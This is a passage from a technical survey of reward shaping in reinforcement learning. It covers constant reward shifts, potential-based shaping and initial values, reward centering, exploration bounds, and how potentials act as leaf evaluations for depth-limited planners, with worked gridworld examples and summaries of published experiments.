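Sorg's experiment with worms and fish, called Fish-or-Bait, tested how much a designer can gain just by adding a constant to the reward. The world is a six-by-six grid with barriers. It has an endless supply of worms in the top right corner and of fish in the bottom right. At each step, the agent moves one square, picks up a worm or eats. It can carry only one worm at a time, and it gets a fish only if it brings an uneaten worm to the bottom right corner.

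The agent observes its position, whether it is carrying a worm, and its hunger. It is satiated for one step after eating a fish, hungry for one step after eating a worm, and famished otherwise. The designer reward is 1 when the agent is satiated, 0.04 when it is hungry and 0 when it is famished, summed over the lifetime without discounting. The agent is an ε-greedy Q-learner with γ = 0.99, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, and its Q-values start at zero.

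For each lifetime from 1,000 to 50,000 steps, in steps of 1,000, Sorg ran two searches. The first searched over agent rewards between −1 and 1 for each hunger state. The second kept the designer's reward and added a constant c between −1 and 1, so the three rewards became 1 + c, 0.04 + c and c. Adding c preserves the designer's preferences, because all histories of the same length gain the same amount. It also shifts the agent's true values by c/(1 − γ) = 100c, so the second search was in effect a search over uniform initial values from −100 to 100.

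On average over 200 runs, the reward from the freer search did better at every lifetime. The advantage was small for lifetimes up to 25,000 steps, because both agents ate worms. It grew for lifetimes from 26,000 steps, where the freer search's reward led the agent to fish. From 40,000 steps, the best constant also led the agent to fish, and the advantage stayed at about 450, equivalent to 450 fish. Fishing takes about 12,000 steps to learn, and an agent that learns it overtakes one that has eaten worms all along at about step 26,000.

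With the best constant c, the reward for eating a worm, 0.04 + c, was slightly positive for lifetimes below about 40,000 steps and slightly negative for longer ones. The table of value estimates starts at zero, so when the reward is positive, the first worm raises the estimate for eating worms above the estimates for untried actions, and the agent returns to eat more. When the reward is negative, the first worm lowers that estimate, and the agent is more likely to try something else.

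Adding a constant cannot make eating a worm worse than staying famished, because it leaves the difference between their rewards at 0.04. At long lifetimes, the freer search could find rewards that penalized eating worms, which stopped the agent from eating its bait on the way to the fish. At lifetimes of about 12,000 to 25,000 steps, the search reversed the designer's ranking, with a high reward for worms and a heavy penalty for fish.

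A higher ε raises the lifetime at which the best reward switches to favoring fishing, because more random actions make it harder for the agent to carry a worm across the grid without eating it.

Fish-or-Bait shows that the best constant can fall well short of the best agent reward, but not that the agent needed different preferences from the designer's. A constant is only the simplest potential, and Sorg acknowledges that the search did not cover every reward with the designer's preference ordering. A potential that is higher while the agent carries a worm, for example, might also have helped it learn to fish sooner.

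### Whether the first update points the right way

The sign of 0.04 + c mattered because it determined whether the first update raised or lowered an estimate. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, state this as a general condition. Let every entry start at Q_init, and let R′ be the shaped reward. The first time the agent takes an action that does not end the episode, the target is R′ + γQ_init. The entry therefore rises if

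R′ > (1 − γ)Q_init

and falls if R′ is smaller. A greedy learner repeats actions whose entries rise. For a potential to guide its early exploration, steps to a higher potential should earn more than (1 − γ)Q_init, steps to a lower potential should earn less, and staying at the same potential should earn no more.

In the three-cell row with Φ = V*, any initial value between −0.61 and 0 achieves this. At an initial value of 0.5, even a correct move lowers its entry, so the learner has to try the alternatives before it settles. At −1, the shaped reward of −0.61 for the left exit is higher than the initial value. If the learner leaves that way first, it never moves right from s0 afterwards, even though the potential contains the complete solution.

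Müller and Kudenko found the same sensitivity on a 25-by-25 grid, also with Φ = V*. With initial values of −1 or 1, the learner failed to converge within 100,000 steps. With 0, it improved quickly but took much longer to become stable, because untried actions had the same estimate as optimal ones. A slightly pessimistic initial value solved this. The paper gives this value as 0.01, but the sign must be an error, because optimal moves earn 0 under this shaping, so their estimates rise only if Q_init is below zero. The value that fits the description is −0.01.

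Initial values are awkward to set in a neural network, so Müller and Kudenko adjust the potential instead. In every non-terminal state they use

Φ_b(s) = Φ(s) + b/(γ − 1), with b = (1 − γ)Q_init − r,

where r is the original reward for an ordinary step. The shift adds b to each ordinary shaped reward, and Q_init and r then drop out of the condition. By Wiewiora's theorem, the learner now acts as if its table had started at Φ(s) + r/(1 − γ). The second term is the value of taking ordinary steps forever, which is a sensible starting point for a learner that has not yet found the goal.

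Terminal states keep a potential of zero, so the last step of an episode receives an extra b/(1 − γ) instead of b. If each step has a reward of −1, γ = 0.95 and the table starts at zero, then b = 1 and the last step of every episode receives an extra 20, whether or not the agent has reached the goal.

Both effects appeared in their main grid experiments, which used γ = 0.95 and a potential based on the exact distance to the goal. When the only reward was 1 at the goal, the learner converged within 250,000 steps only if b equalled (1 − γ)Q_init, which is −0.05, 0 and 0.05 per step for initial values of −1, 0 and 1. When each step gave a reward of −1 instead, again only the matching shift led to convergence, and not in every run. The learner learned very quickly in some runs, but in others it kept returning to a square where an earlier episode had run out of time, collecting the extra reward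 there.

They also tested the shift on two standard control tasks with DQN. In Cart Pole, the agent earns 1 for each step it keeps a pole balanced, and the potential was higher the more upright the pole. The agent learned faster than without shaping when the shift was zero or negative, but its performance stayed close to zero when the shift was positive. Because γ was 0.99, a positive shift b also adds 100b to the reward on the step when the pole falls, which may partly explain the poor performance.

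In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must get out of a valley, and the agent loses 1 per step until it does. The potential was the car's speed. The agent solved the task reliably only with shifts of 0 and 1, and it did best with the predicted shift of 1. The initial values mattered less here than in the grid. Untrained networks' value estimates ranged from about −1 to 1, which would change the ideal b by no more than 0.01.

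Adding a constant to a continuous potential cannot make the shaping reward positive for every move to a state with higher potential. If Φ(s) is positive, a move that raises the potential by less than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ still earns a negative shaping reward. Müller and Kudenko reduce the problem by using potentials that grow exponentially towards the goal.

### Shifted potentials with PPO

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested a shift of this kind with PPO, and it did not help. Their agent had to find the one opening in a wall on a nine-by-nine grid. The potential was minus the walking distance to the goal, divided by that distance at the start. With a potential below zero, an agent that stands still earns a small positive reward on each step, which violates the third of Müller and Kudenko's requirements.

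When the agent could see only a five-by-five patch, three of ten shaped runs never learned the task and ended in loops. In those runs, an episode that ran out of time collected 2.51 to 2.77 in undiscounted reward, compared with 2.11 to 2.14 for one that reached the goal, which seemed to explain the loops. Khabibullaev and Dandekar then raised the potential by 1, which turned the reward for standing still into a penalty. Two of ten runs still never learned the task, while all ten runs without shaping learned it. The cause is still unknown, but they suggest that the critic may be unable to learn the shaped values from such a small view, or that reward normalisation may interfere. Ten runs per condition are too few to tell whether the shift made any difference.

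The rule that terminal potentials must be zero had a clearer effect in a version with lava in place of the wall. With straight-line distance as the potential, a step into the lava from halfway to the goal raises the potential from −0.5 to 0 and earns about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Dying is never optimal, because the discounted shaping rewards add up to the same total however the episode ends. But by Wiewiora's theorem, this shaping works like an initial estimate of −0.5, and dying earns 0, which is higher.

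With this potential and a seven-by-seven view, 53% of training episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in the lava, compared with 23% without shaping and 29% with walking distance as the potential.

### Constant shifts in deep reinforcement learning

In *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) added a constant b to the reward to control how much a deep Q-learner explores. A network's estimates usually start near zero. A positive b raises all the correct values by b/(1 − γ), so actions missing from the training data look worse by comparison. A negative b makes those actions look better.

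Pessimism is useful when an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data and cannot test its guesses. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, a positive shift improved two standard algorithms for this setting, and a negative shift made them worse. For simulated robots that learn by acting, Sun and colleagues trained three value networks on the same experience with shifts of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and picked one network at random for each policy update. This method did better than the standard algorithm, TD3, in all five environments.

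They also found that one exploration bonus, random network distillation, had the opposite of its intended effect. It rewards the agent for visiting unfamiliar states. Early in training every state is unfamiliar, so the bonus amounts to a positive constant and makes a Q-learner pessimistic. Adding it to DQN made exploration worse on Mountain Car and four maze tasks. Subtracting a constant from the bonus, so that it was never positive, made exploration better than with DQN alone.

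Müller and Kudenko object that Sun and colleagues ignore terminal states. The argument that a constant is harmless assumes a task that never ends, but several of Sun and colleagues' test tasks do end. In such tasks, adding the same number to every reward can change the optimal policy, as it did in the three-cell row. A negative constant just gives the agent another reason to hurry if reaching the goal is the only way to end an episode, but if failure also ends it, the agent has a reason to fail sooner. A potential that is constant except at terminal states would have the same effect on exploration without this risk.

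Sun and colleagues say they have no theory for choosing the constant. Müller and Kudenko's formula gives a constant only when nearly all steps earn the same reward. The constant that *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* added to its rewards was also meant to counter a lack of exploration.

### Reward centering

Other researchers treat a constant in the reward as a nuisance to remove. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, start from a decomposition of a policy's values in a task that never ends:

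v(s) = r(π)/(1 − γ) + ṽ(s) + e(s).

Here r(π) is the average reward per step under policy π, ṽ(s) measures how much better than average it is to start in s, and e(s) is an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1. The first term is the same in every state, so it does not affect the choice of action, but a learner has to estimate it separately for each state.

Their example is a loop of three states, A, B and C, with a reward of 3 for the step from A to B and 0 for the other two. At γ = 0.99 the values are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99, so a 2% error in one estimate can erase the difference between the best state and the worst. If we subtract the average reward, which is 1, from every reward, the values become 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01.

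Reward centering subtracts an estimate R̄ of the average reward from each reward the agent receives. The simple version uses a running average of past rewards as R̄. This average reflects how the agent behaves while exploring, which for a Q-learner differs from the policy it is learning about. An error of k in R̄ leaves an offset of k/(1 − γ) in the values. The value-based version therefore adjusts R̄ by a small multiple of the temporal-difference error that also updates the values.

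Naik and colleagues tested the value-based version on a queue, where a Q-learner decides which jobs to admit to a group of servers. At γ = 0.99, the typical size of the learned values was 268 without centering and 0.42 with it. At γ = 0.999, it was 1,434 without centering, only about half the correct size of nearly 2,700 implied by the average reward of about 2.7. They also tried adding −8, −4, 4 or 8 to all the rewards. The ordinary learner behaved very differently depending on the constant, while the centered one learned at about the same rate with each.

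Larger tests have confirmed that adding a constant to the reward can badly damage learning. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) added 100 to every reward in 15 simulated robot tasks and trained four common algorithms (DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO). At a discount factor of 0.99, this constant raises every correct value by 10,000. In one running task, the algorithms lost 93%, 96%, 55% and 70% of their improvement over random behaviour, respectively. In a humanoid task, DDPG, TD3 and SAC ended up worse than random.

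With value-based centering, the algorithms were no longer sensitive to such constants. Centering also improved performance on the original rewards, by an average of 51% for DDPG, 22% for TD3, 158% for SAC and 9% for PPO. Excluding one swimming task, the average for SAC is 7%. Unlike Naik and colleagues, Wan and colleagues found that performance still declined at very large discount factors, though much less than without centering.

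Researchers have not settled which version of centering to use. In Wan and colleagues' tests, the running average helped less than the value-based version, but *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) uses the running average and cites evidence that it can work just as well with SAC. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) argues that value-based centering can become unstable in deep networks, depending on how the program computes the error that updates R̄.

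The amount to subtract also depends on how many steps a transition covers. *ReBound* (2026) trains a driving agent that continues after a collision, and treats the whole recovery as one transition. For a transition of L steps, it subtracts R̄(1 − γᴸ)/(1 − γ) instead of R̄, so that all values shift by the same constant.

Centering can't be applied directly to tasks that end. Naik and colleagues give the example of a grid where every step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. The average reward is −1, so centering turns every reward into 0 and makes all policies equally good. A potential that is zero at the goal and constant everywhere else avoids this, as shown above.

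## How much shaping changes the experience an agent needs

A constant potential that drops to zero at the goal can cut the number of moves an agent takes to find the goal from millions to hundreds, even though it contains no information about where the goal is. More informative potentials can save further experience, but the savings depend on how the learner uses the potential, and some of the proved savings don't come from adding it to the reward.

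### Reaching a goal for the first time

Suppose an agent starts in the first cell of a row of 20, with a goal beyond the last one. In each cell, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the first cell. The only reward is 1 at the goal. A greedy Q-learner that starts with a table of zeros and breaks ties at random learns nothing until it reaches the goal, because every update replaces a zero with a zero. It has to make 20 forward moves in a row by chance, which takes about 2.1 million moves on average, and each extra cell roughly doubles that number.

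Earlier researchers had concluded that Q-learning without prior knowledge can take exponential time on such tasks, even when moves never fail. In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Koenig and Simmons (1996) proved that it takes polynomial time if the designer either penalises every action or changes the initial Q-values.

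Shaping connects these two remedies. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of 1 everywhere except at the goal, each ordinary step earns 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 and the last step earns 1 − 1 = 0. By Wiewiora's theorem, this penalty has the same effect as starting the table at 1.

A short derivation shows why the penalty works. Suppose each step earns −1, the learning rate is 1, there is no discount, and the agent can reach the goal from every state. Let U(s) be the highest entry in state s. A greedy step from s to s′ replaces an entry equal to U(s) with U(s′) − 1, so the sum of the whole table changes by U(s′) − U(s) − 1. If every action moves the agent to a different state, the intermediate U terms cancel, and after t steps the sum is U(current state) − t, which is at most −t. But no entry falls below its correct value, which is minus the number of moves to the goal. So t can't exceed the total of those numbers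 of moves over all states and actions. With n states and A actions, that total is at most roughly An².

In the row of 20 cells, the total is 630. The first cell's backward action leaves the agent in place, which adds at most 20 to that, so the agent reaches the goal within 650 moves. The discounted version makes the same choices, and its table has 0.9ᵏ − 1 wherever the undiscounted table has −k. The penalty makes actions the agent has tried look worse than untried ones, so the agent searches systematically.

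Koenig and Simmons also showed that learning a model of the actions, or knowing something about how the states are connected, further reduces the time. A plain penalty is riskier where there are traps, such as the staircases for indoor robots that Koenig and Liu (2000) considered in *Representations of Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, because, unlike the potential, it can give the agent a reason to fail sooner.

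### The reward horizon

A potential that does contain information about the goal can reduce how far ahead an agent must look to choose well. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, call this distance the reward horizon. An environment has a reward horizon of H if, in every state that the optimal policy visits, the best plan for the next H steps begins with the optimal action. That plan must also beat the alternatives by a margin the agent can detect despite the noise in returns.

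The reward horizon of the three-cell row is 3, because an agent in s0 that looks fewer than 3 steps ahead prefers the left exit. Shaping with Φ = V* reduces the horizon to 1.

Laud and DeJong built an algorithm around this quantity. In each new state, it tries all plans of length H often enough to identify the best, assigns that plan's first action to the state, and moves on to the states that follow. The number of episodes it needs grows exponentially with H and depends on how many states matter for good behaviour, not on the total number of states. If there are two actions and they never fail, reducing H from 10 to 5 cuts the number of plans per state from 1,024 to 32.

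For random transitions, their bound is too optimistic. It assumes there are at most kᴴ⁻¹Aᴴ plans, where k is the largest number of states an action can lead to. With k = 2, A = 2 and H = 3, that is 32 plans. But a plan has to specify an action for each state that might come up, so there can be 128.

They also tested the idea on an ordinary ε-greedy Q-learner that controlled a simulated walking machine for about 30 actions per episode. They took a shaping reward that already worked well and delayed it, giving the learner its average every 5 or 15 actions. The table gives the number of episodes before the average distance walked first reached 11 metres, over ten runs.

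| Shaping reward | Episodes |
|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 |
| Every 5 actions | 2,700 |
| Every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| None | 7,000 |

The fivefold difference is good evidence that prompt feedback speeds up learning, but weaker evidence about potential-based shaping, because Laud and DeJong do not say that their shaping reward was potential-based.

### Using a potential to rule out states

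Some learners explore by optimism. They add a bonus to the value of any action they have seldom tried, so they keep trying it until they have enough evidence that another is better. UCBVI, a standard optimistic algorithm, estimates the transition probabilities from counts and plans with them. Its bonus is roughly proportional to H/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has tried the action and H is now the length of an episode. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, H is also the highest possible return.

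Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, replaced this crude limit with a designer's guess Ṽ(s) at the optimal value of each state. The guess has to satisfy V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s) everywhere for some number β ≥ 1. It enters the algorithm in two places:

- The bonus becomes roughly βṼ/√N, which is smaller and so fades sooner.
- The algorithm clips its value estimate for each state at βṼ(s).

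Clipping lets the agent skip parts of the environment. Suppose an action's reward plus the average of βṼ over the next states is less than V*(s) by at least Δ. After on the order of (βṼ_max/Δ)² tries, where Ṽ_max is the largest value of Ṽ, the action's estimate drops below that of the best action and the agent stops choosing it. The agent then also stops visiting every state it can reach only through such actions.

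Gupta and colleagues proved a bound on regret, the total return the agent loses by not acting optimally from the start. The main term grows with the square root of the number of states that remain, rather than of all states, and a factor of H² shrinks to HβṼ_max. The rest of the bound grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes.

The guess has to be fairly accurate for this to help. In a long corridor with a discount of 0.9 and a single reward at the end, a step away from the goal is worth 0.81 times the value of the current cell. If βṼ can be as high as βV*, clipping is guaranteed to rule out that step only when β is below 1/0.81, or about 1.23. A very high guess satisfies the condition everywhere but doesn't rule out any steps.

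In small simulated mazes, clipping usually helped more than the smaller bonus. The benefit was largest when the agent started in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end, because the agent could ignore the other half. It was smaller when the agent and the goal started at opposite ends, because there was little to ignore. Setting β to 1.2 or 1.5 gave similar results, but very large values slowed learning.

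This algorithm never adds Ṽ to the reward, but Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) do in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*. They use it as an ordinary potential Φ in an optimistic version of Q-learning that also clips its values, and they require V* ≤ Φ ≤ H. Shaping reduces the regret bound from order H⁶ to order H⁵ for actions that the potential helps to rule out, and leaves the order unchanged for other actions. This gain is much smaller than going from exponential to polynomial time. Both regret bounds are upper bounds, so the reduction does not prove that shaping speeds up learning in any particular task.

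### Shortening the horizon at the cost of bias

Shaping with V* makes the best action recognisable from the immediate reward alone, but an ordinary learner with a discount factor of 0.99 still tries to estimate the distant future. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, therefore also reduce the discount factor. Given a heuristic h, a guess at V*, and a number λ between 0 and 1, the agent learns with

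reward r + (1 − λ)γh(s′) and discount factor λγ.

At λ = 1 this is the original problem. At λ = 0 the agent looks only one step ahead and relies on h for everything after that. For any λ, using this reward and discount is equivalent, up to potential-based shaping, to adding h as a potential and multiplying the discount factor by λ.

Cheng and colleagues proved that a policy's loss in the original problem is the sum of a regret term and a bias term. The regret term measures how far the agent is from solving the modified problem, and the agent can usually reduce it with less experience when λ is small. The bias term measures what is lost by solving the modified problem instead of the original one, and is zero if h = V*.

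In the three-cell row, λ = 0.4 gives a discount factor of 0.36. With h = 0, the right exit is worth only 0.13 from s0, so even a learner with unlimited experience takes the left exit and loses 0.61. With h = V*, the learner takes the right exit.

If h differs from V* by at most ε after adding a suitable constant, the bias is at most ε(1 − λγ)²/(1 − γ)². With λ = 0.4 and γ = 0.9, this is about 41ε, so the guarantee is useful only when ε is very small. But a heuristic can be useful without being close to V*. In a ten-cell example, the values of a random policy worked well because they rose and fell in the same places as V*, while the values of a short-sighted policy worked badly even though that policy earned more reward from the start state.

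In theory, heuristic-guided learning works better when h is too low than when it is too high, whereas the optimistic learners above need guesses that are too high. An optimistic learner tests a guess that is too high and discovers the error, but it may never visit a state whose guess is too low. In heuristic-guided learning, h replaces rewards the agent never checks, so if h is too high for a bad state, the agent can keep going there indefinitely. Cheng and colleagues reduce this risk by raising λ towards 1 during training.

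Cheng and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robot tasks with SAC and 30 random seeds. It learned faster than plain SAC on all five, though only slightly on one, and on another it may have settled on a worse solution. Using the same heuristics as ordinary potentials made SAC perform worse than it did without shaping. They attribute this to SAC's sensitivity to reward scale and to the unchanged horizon.

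### The effective horizon

In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) measured which tasks standard algorithms can solve. They computed exact values for 155 deterministic tasks from Atari and other benchmarks. In 104 of them, an agent can act optimally by always picking the action that would be best if all later actions were random. PPO found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of these tasks, but in only 15 of the other 51.

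The three-cell row also has this property. Moving right from s0 and then acting at random has a value of about 0.41, more than the 0.2 at the left exit, even though the reward horizon is 3.

Laidlaw and colleagues turned the observation into a measure of difficulty by analysing a simple algorithm called GORP. At each step of an episode, GORP tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with random actions until the episode ends, and repeats this m times. It then keeps the first action of the sequence with the highest average return. For episodes of T steps and A actions, this takes T²Aᵏm steps of experience. The effective horizon is the smallest value of k + log_A m for which GORP finds an optimal policy at least half the time. It is about T if only one sequence of T actions earns a reward, but grows only with the logarithm of T if every correct action earns one.

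Laidlaw and colleagues describe shaping as a way to turn the first kind of task into the second. This can't work for GORP if the potential is zero at the end of the episode. GORP compares returns that run to the end, and such a potential changes all the returns from a state by the same amount, so GORP makes the same choices and the effective horizon stays the same. The effective horizon can change only if some potential remains at the end, and Grześ showed that this can also change the optimal policy. Even when the effective horizon stays the same, estimates of it could change, because the formula that bounds it depends on the size of the values.

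Measurements on shaped rewards have given mixed results. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 shaped versions of 33 small grid tasks and compared the predicted change in learning time with the actual change.

| Measure | Correlation for PPO | Correlation for DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Number of steps whose rewards the agent must consider | 0.20 | 0.70 |

The measure in the second row resembles the reward horizon, and it predicted the effect on DQN better. Three older measures always predict no change because they ignore the reward. Their typical error was a factor of only 1.3 for PPO and 1.9 for DQN, so shaping typically changed learning time by no more than that. These figures may leave out tasks that an algorithm could solve only with shaping, since a ratio requires a learning time both with and without it.

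### The agent's own estimates as a potential

A designer who has no guess at V* can use the agent's current one. In Bootstrapped Reward Shaping, Adamczyk and colleagues set the potential at each training step n to

Φₙ(s) = η maxₐ Qₙ(s, a),

where the constant η sets the strength of the shaping. The potential changes whenever the estimates do, so the usual argument for convergence needs repeating. One round of updates multiplies the largest difference between two tables by at most |η| + γ|1 + η|. This is below 1, so the estimates converge, if

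−1 < η < (1 − γ)/(1 + γ).

The final Q-values are Q*(s, a) − V*(s)η/(1 + η). As with a fixed potential, the ranking of actions is correct.

Adamczyk and colleagues added this shaping to DQN and trained it on 40 Atari games for ten million steps, with five runs per setting. The median score rose from 45% to 60% of human performance. When they picked the best of six η values for each game, scores improved by more than 10% in 21 games and fell in six. Picking the value after seeing the scores exaggerates the number of improvements.

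With γ = 0.99, the convergence proof only covers η below about 0.005, but the best overall value was about 2. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from shaping itself. For a simpler algorithm that learns only state values, Adamczyk and colleagues proved that the method is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the reward by 1 + η. At η = 2, that triples the learning rate, and the Atari runs used the same nominal learning rate for every η. Bahrpeyma lists as an open problem how the speed at which a shaping reward adapts is related to the learner's stability.

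### Potentials over the agent's whole history

Curiosity bonuses also change during learning, because they depend on what the agent has already seen. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) extends potentials to such cases by treating learning as a decision problem. The agent starts with a prior, a probability for each environment it might be in. The state in this problem is the agent's entire history h of observations, actions and rewards. A policy picks an action after every possible history, so it is a complete learning algorithm. The best policy, called Bayes-optimal, explores exactly as much as the prior justifies.

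If the extra reward for extending a history h to h′ is γΦ(h′) − Φ(h), the terms telescope over the agent's lifetime under the same conditions as they do for potentials over states, so the Bayes-optimal learning algorithm stays the same.

For example, suppose the right exit of the three-cell row gives 1 in every episode with probability 0.1 and otherwise never gives anything, and the agent's life lasts two episodes. Without discounting, taking the left exit twice earns 0.4. Trying the right exit first earns 0.1 on average in the first episode and 0.28 in the second, a total of 0.38. The Bayes-optimal learner therefore doesn't explore, though it would with three episodes. A curiosity bonus of 0.1 for trying the right exit raises the total for exploring to 0.48, so the learner explores and earns 0.02 less of the designer reward on average. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises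 by 0.1 when the agent tries the right exit, the agent loses that 0.1 at the end of its life, so it still takes the left exit.

This protection depends on the learner taking into account the later deduction that offsets the 0.1. A Q-learner with one entry per cell and action doesn't optimise over histories, and it may act on the 0.1 long before the deduction affects its estimates. Even a fixed potential over cells, a special case of a potential over histories, changes what such a learner does. Shaping with V* kept the greedy learner described earlier from getting stuck at the left exit, although that shaping doesn't change the Bayes-optimal learning algorithm.

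### Misleading potentials

A potential can also make the greedy learner perform worse. Let Φ be −1 in s1 and 0 everywhere else. The first move right from s0 then earns −0.9, which pushes the entry for that move below zero. The entry for moving left is never negative, so the learner moves right from s0 at most once per lifetime. The optimal policy is still to go right, but the learner now settles on the left exit in every lifetime.

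Li and colleagues studied how misleading potentials can arise from recorded data. In their example, a walking robot's state has a true value of 5.0 when the robot is unstable and 5.5 when it is stable. The recordings come from an incompetent demonstrator who reacted to something the robot can't observe. Standard methods applied to these recordings give values of −23 and −42, so a potential based on them penalises the robot for becoming stable. Li and colleagues instead computed upper limits on the true values that allow for the hidden influence. When they combined these recordings with a competent demonstrator's, the limits were 9.0 and 9.5, which differ by the correct amount, 0.5.

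Li and colleagues then measured the effect in grid worlds where wind can push the agent into lava. Some demonstrators could sense the wind and took a short, risky route when it was calm. Potentials based on their apparent success slowed a learner that could not sense the wind, because it kept trying the same route and being punished. The learner learned the safe route efficiently with the upper limits as potentials. An unshaped learner also did badly, but they attribute this mainly to initial values that were far too high for these tasks, so the fairest comparison is between the potentials.

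Existing theory bounds the harm only under conditions that exclude many bad potentials. Gupta and colleagues' bound gets worse as β grows, and no β works if the guess is zero in a state with positive value. Li and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover potentials below V*. Cheng and colleagues bound how much a bad heuristic can bias the solution, but not how long the agent takes to find it.

Shaping can delay a greedy Q-learner forever, because the potential of −1 in s1 traps it. An ε-greedy learner eventually escapes, but lowering the potential can make the delay as long as we like. If the potential in s1 is −M, the learner acts as if its unshaped estimates there started at −M. With a learning rate of 0.1, each visit to s1 removes about a tenth of the error, so every tenfold increase in M requires about 22 more visits. An agent that moves right from s0 only 5% of the time has to pass through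 s0 about 440 times to make those 22 visits.

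## Agents that plan a few steps ahead or with a wrong model

A depth-limited planner never corrects a misleading potential because it applies the potential again at every decision, whereas a Q-learner that explores at random eventually does, because its updates overwrite the initial values.

### A potential evaluates the states where planning stops

A planner of depth d compares paths of d steps that all begin in its current state x₀. Along a path through x₁, x₂, …, x_d, the shaping rewards telescope as before, so the discounted total is

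(total of the original rewards) + γᵈΦ(x_d) − Φ(x₀).

The middle term vanishes for a perfect optimiser in a task that never ends, but it remains here because planning stops after d steps. The last term is the same for every path, so it doesn't affect which path the agent chooses. If a path reaches an exit early, the potential there is zero, so the middle term adds nothing.

The planner also averages over chance outcomes and takes the best action in each imagined state, but the result still holds. Let Q_d^Φ be the values that the planner's recursion gives if a state at depth zero counts as Φ(s) instead of 0. The planned values under the shaped reward are then

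Q′_d(s, a) = Q_d^Φ(s, a) − Φ(s).

At depth 1 this follows directly from the definitions. At greater depths, the shaped value of the next state s′ is lower by Φ(s′). After discounting, this reduction cancels the γΦ(s′) term in the shaping reward and leaves only −Φ(s).

For an agent that plans a few steps ahead, shaping has the same effect as keeping the original reward and adding an estimate Φ of the value of each state where planning stops. Chess programs do this when they look a few moves ahead and score the resulting positions, as Claude Shannon proposed in 1950. This is usually called leaf evaluation, because the final states are the leaves of the tree of possible futures.

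### Harmless changes for planners and for learners

Multiplying the reward by a positive number never changes a greedy planner's choices. In a task that never ends, adding a constant k to every reward doesn't change them either, because it adds the same amount, k(1 − γᵈ)/(1 − γ), to every path of d steps. Raising the potential by the same amount in every state also leaves the planner's choices unchanged, but Müller and Kudenko found that such a shift can determine whether a Q-learner learns its task at all.

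| Change to the reward | Greedy Q-learner with initial values of zero | Greedy planner of depth d |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by a positive number | same behaviour | same behaviour |
| Add a constant, in a task that never ends | may explore differently | same behaviour |
| Shape with a potential that varies between states | acts as if it had other initial values, which experience overwrites | acts as if it had a leaf evaluation, at every decision |

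The rule that combines shaping with scaling also applies here, with the leaf evaluation L in place of the initial values. A greedy planner behaves the same if the designer replaces R with cR + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) and L with cL − Φ.

Adding a constant to every reward can still hurt performance in tasks that end. If every step in the three-cell row earns an extra 1, a three-step planner in s2 values leaving immediately at 2, and stepping back to s1, returning and then leaving at 3.52, so it steps back. Each time it returns to s2, it makes the same comparison and steps back again, so it never leaves.

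### A potential that helps and a potential that traps

With Φ = V* and a potential of zero at the exits, a one-step planner switches from the left exit to the right, because moving right from s0 now earns 0 and moving left earns −0.61. Equivalently, the planner uses V* to evaluate the leaves, which gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for moving right and 0.2 for moving left. With this potential and an accurate model, a planner of any depth computes the correct Q-values minus V*(s).

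Now let Φ be 2 in s1 and zero elsewhere. The optimal policy still moves right in every cell, and a three-step planner followed it before the change. After the change, the planner still moves right from s0 and s1. In s2, it can leave for a reward of 1 or follow a path that ends in s1 after three moves, which it values at 0.9³ × 2 = 1.458. It therefore steps back to s1, returns to s2 and faces the same choice, so it moves between s1 and s2 forever and earns nothing.

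The agent receives a reward of 1.8 for entering s1 and −2 for leaving it. The three-step path from s2 enters s1 twice but leaves it only once, because the second departure is just beyond the planner's horizon. A planner of depth 5 falls into the same loop. Planners of depth 7 or more act optimally, because 0.9⁷ × 2 is about 0.96, which is less than the reward of 1 at the exit.

More generally, if Φ is within ε of V* everywhere, planning d steps ahead with a correct model loses at most 2γᵈε/(1 − γ) of return. This standard bound holds because each further step of exact planning shrinks the error in the values by a factor of γ. *Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (2018) states that a one-step planner with an imperfect potential can lose on the order of ε/(1 − γ), and recommends looking further ahead.

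Cooke, Klyne and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping*, looked for a potential that reduces the planning depth a task requires. For each state s, they chose the midpoint between V*(s) and the highest Q-value in s when all later actions are random. In the three-cell row, this gives potentials of about 0.61, 0.77 and 1, which let a one-step planner act optimally.

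An experiment on a five-by-five grid used DQN's learning speed as a stand-in for planning depth. It compared three rewards that have the same optimal policy, with 500 runs for each. DQN learned faster with the shaped reward than with the original. With the third reward, which a standard method had inferred from optimal behaviour, DQN got stuck and never reached the goal.

The argument for the midpoint is weaker than the experiment. Cooke and colleagues derive the midpoint by minimising a formula that contains the logarithm of a product of two values. At the midpoint, one of these values is usually negative and the other positive, so their product is negative and its logarithm is undefined. The potential also requires V*, and Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who knows V* has already solved the task.

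### What a reward can do that a leaf evaluation cannot

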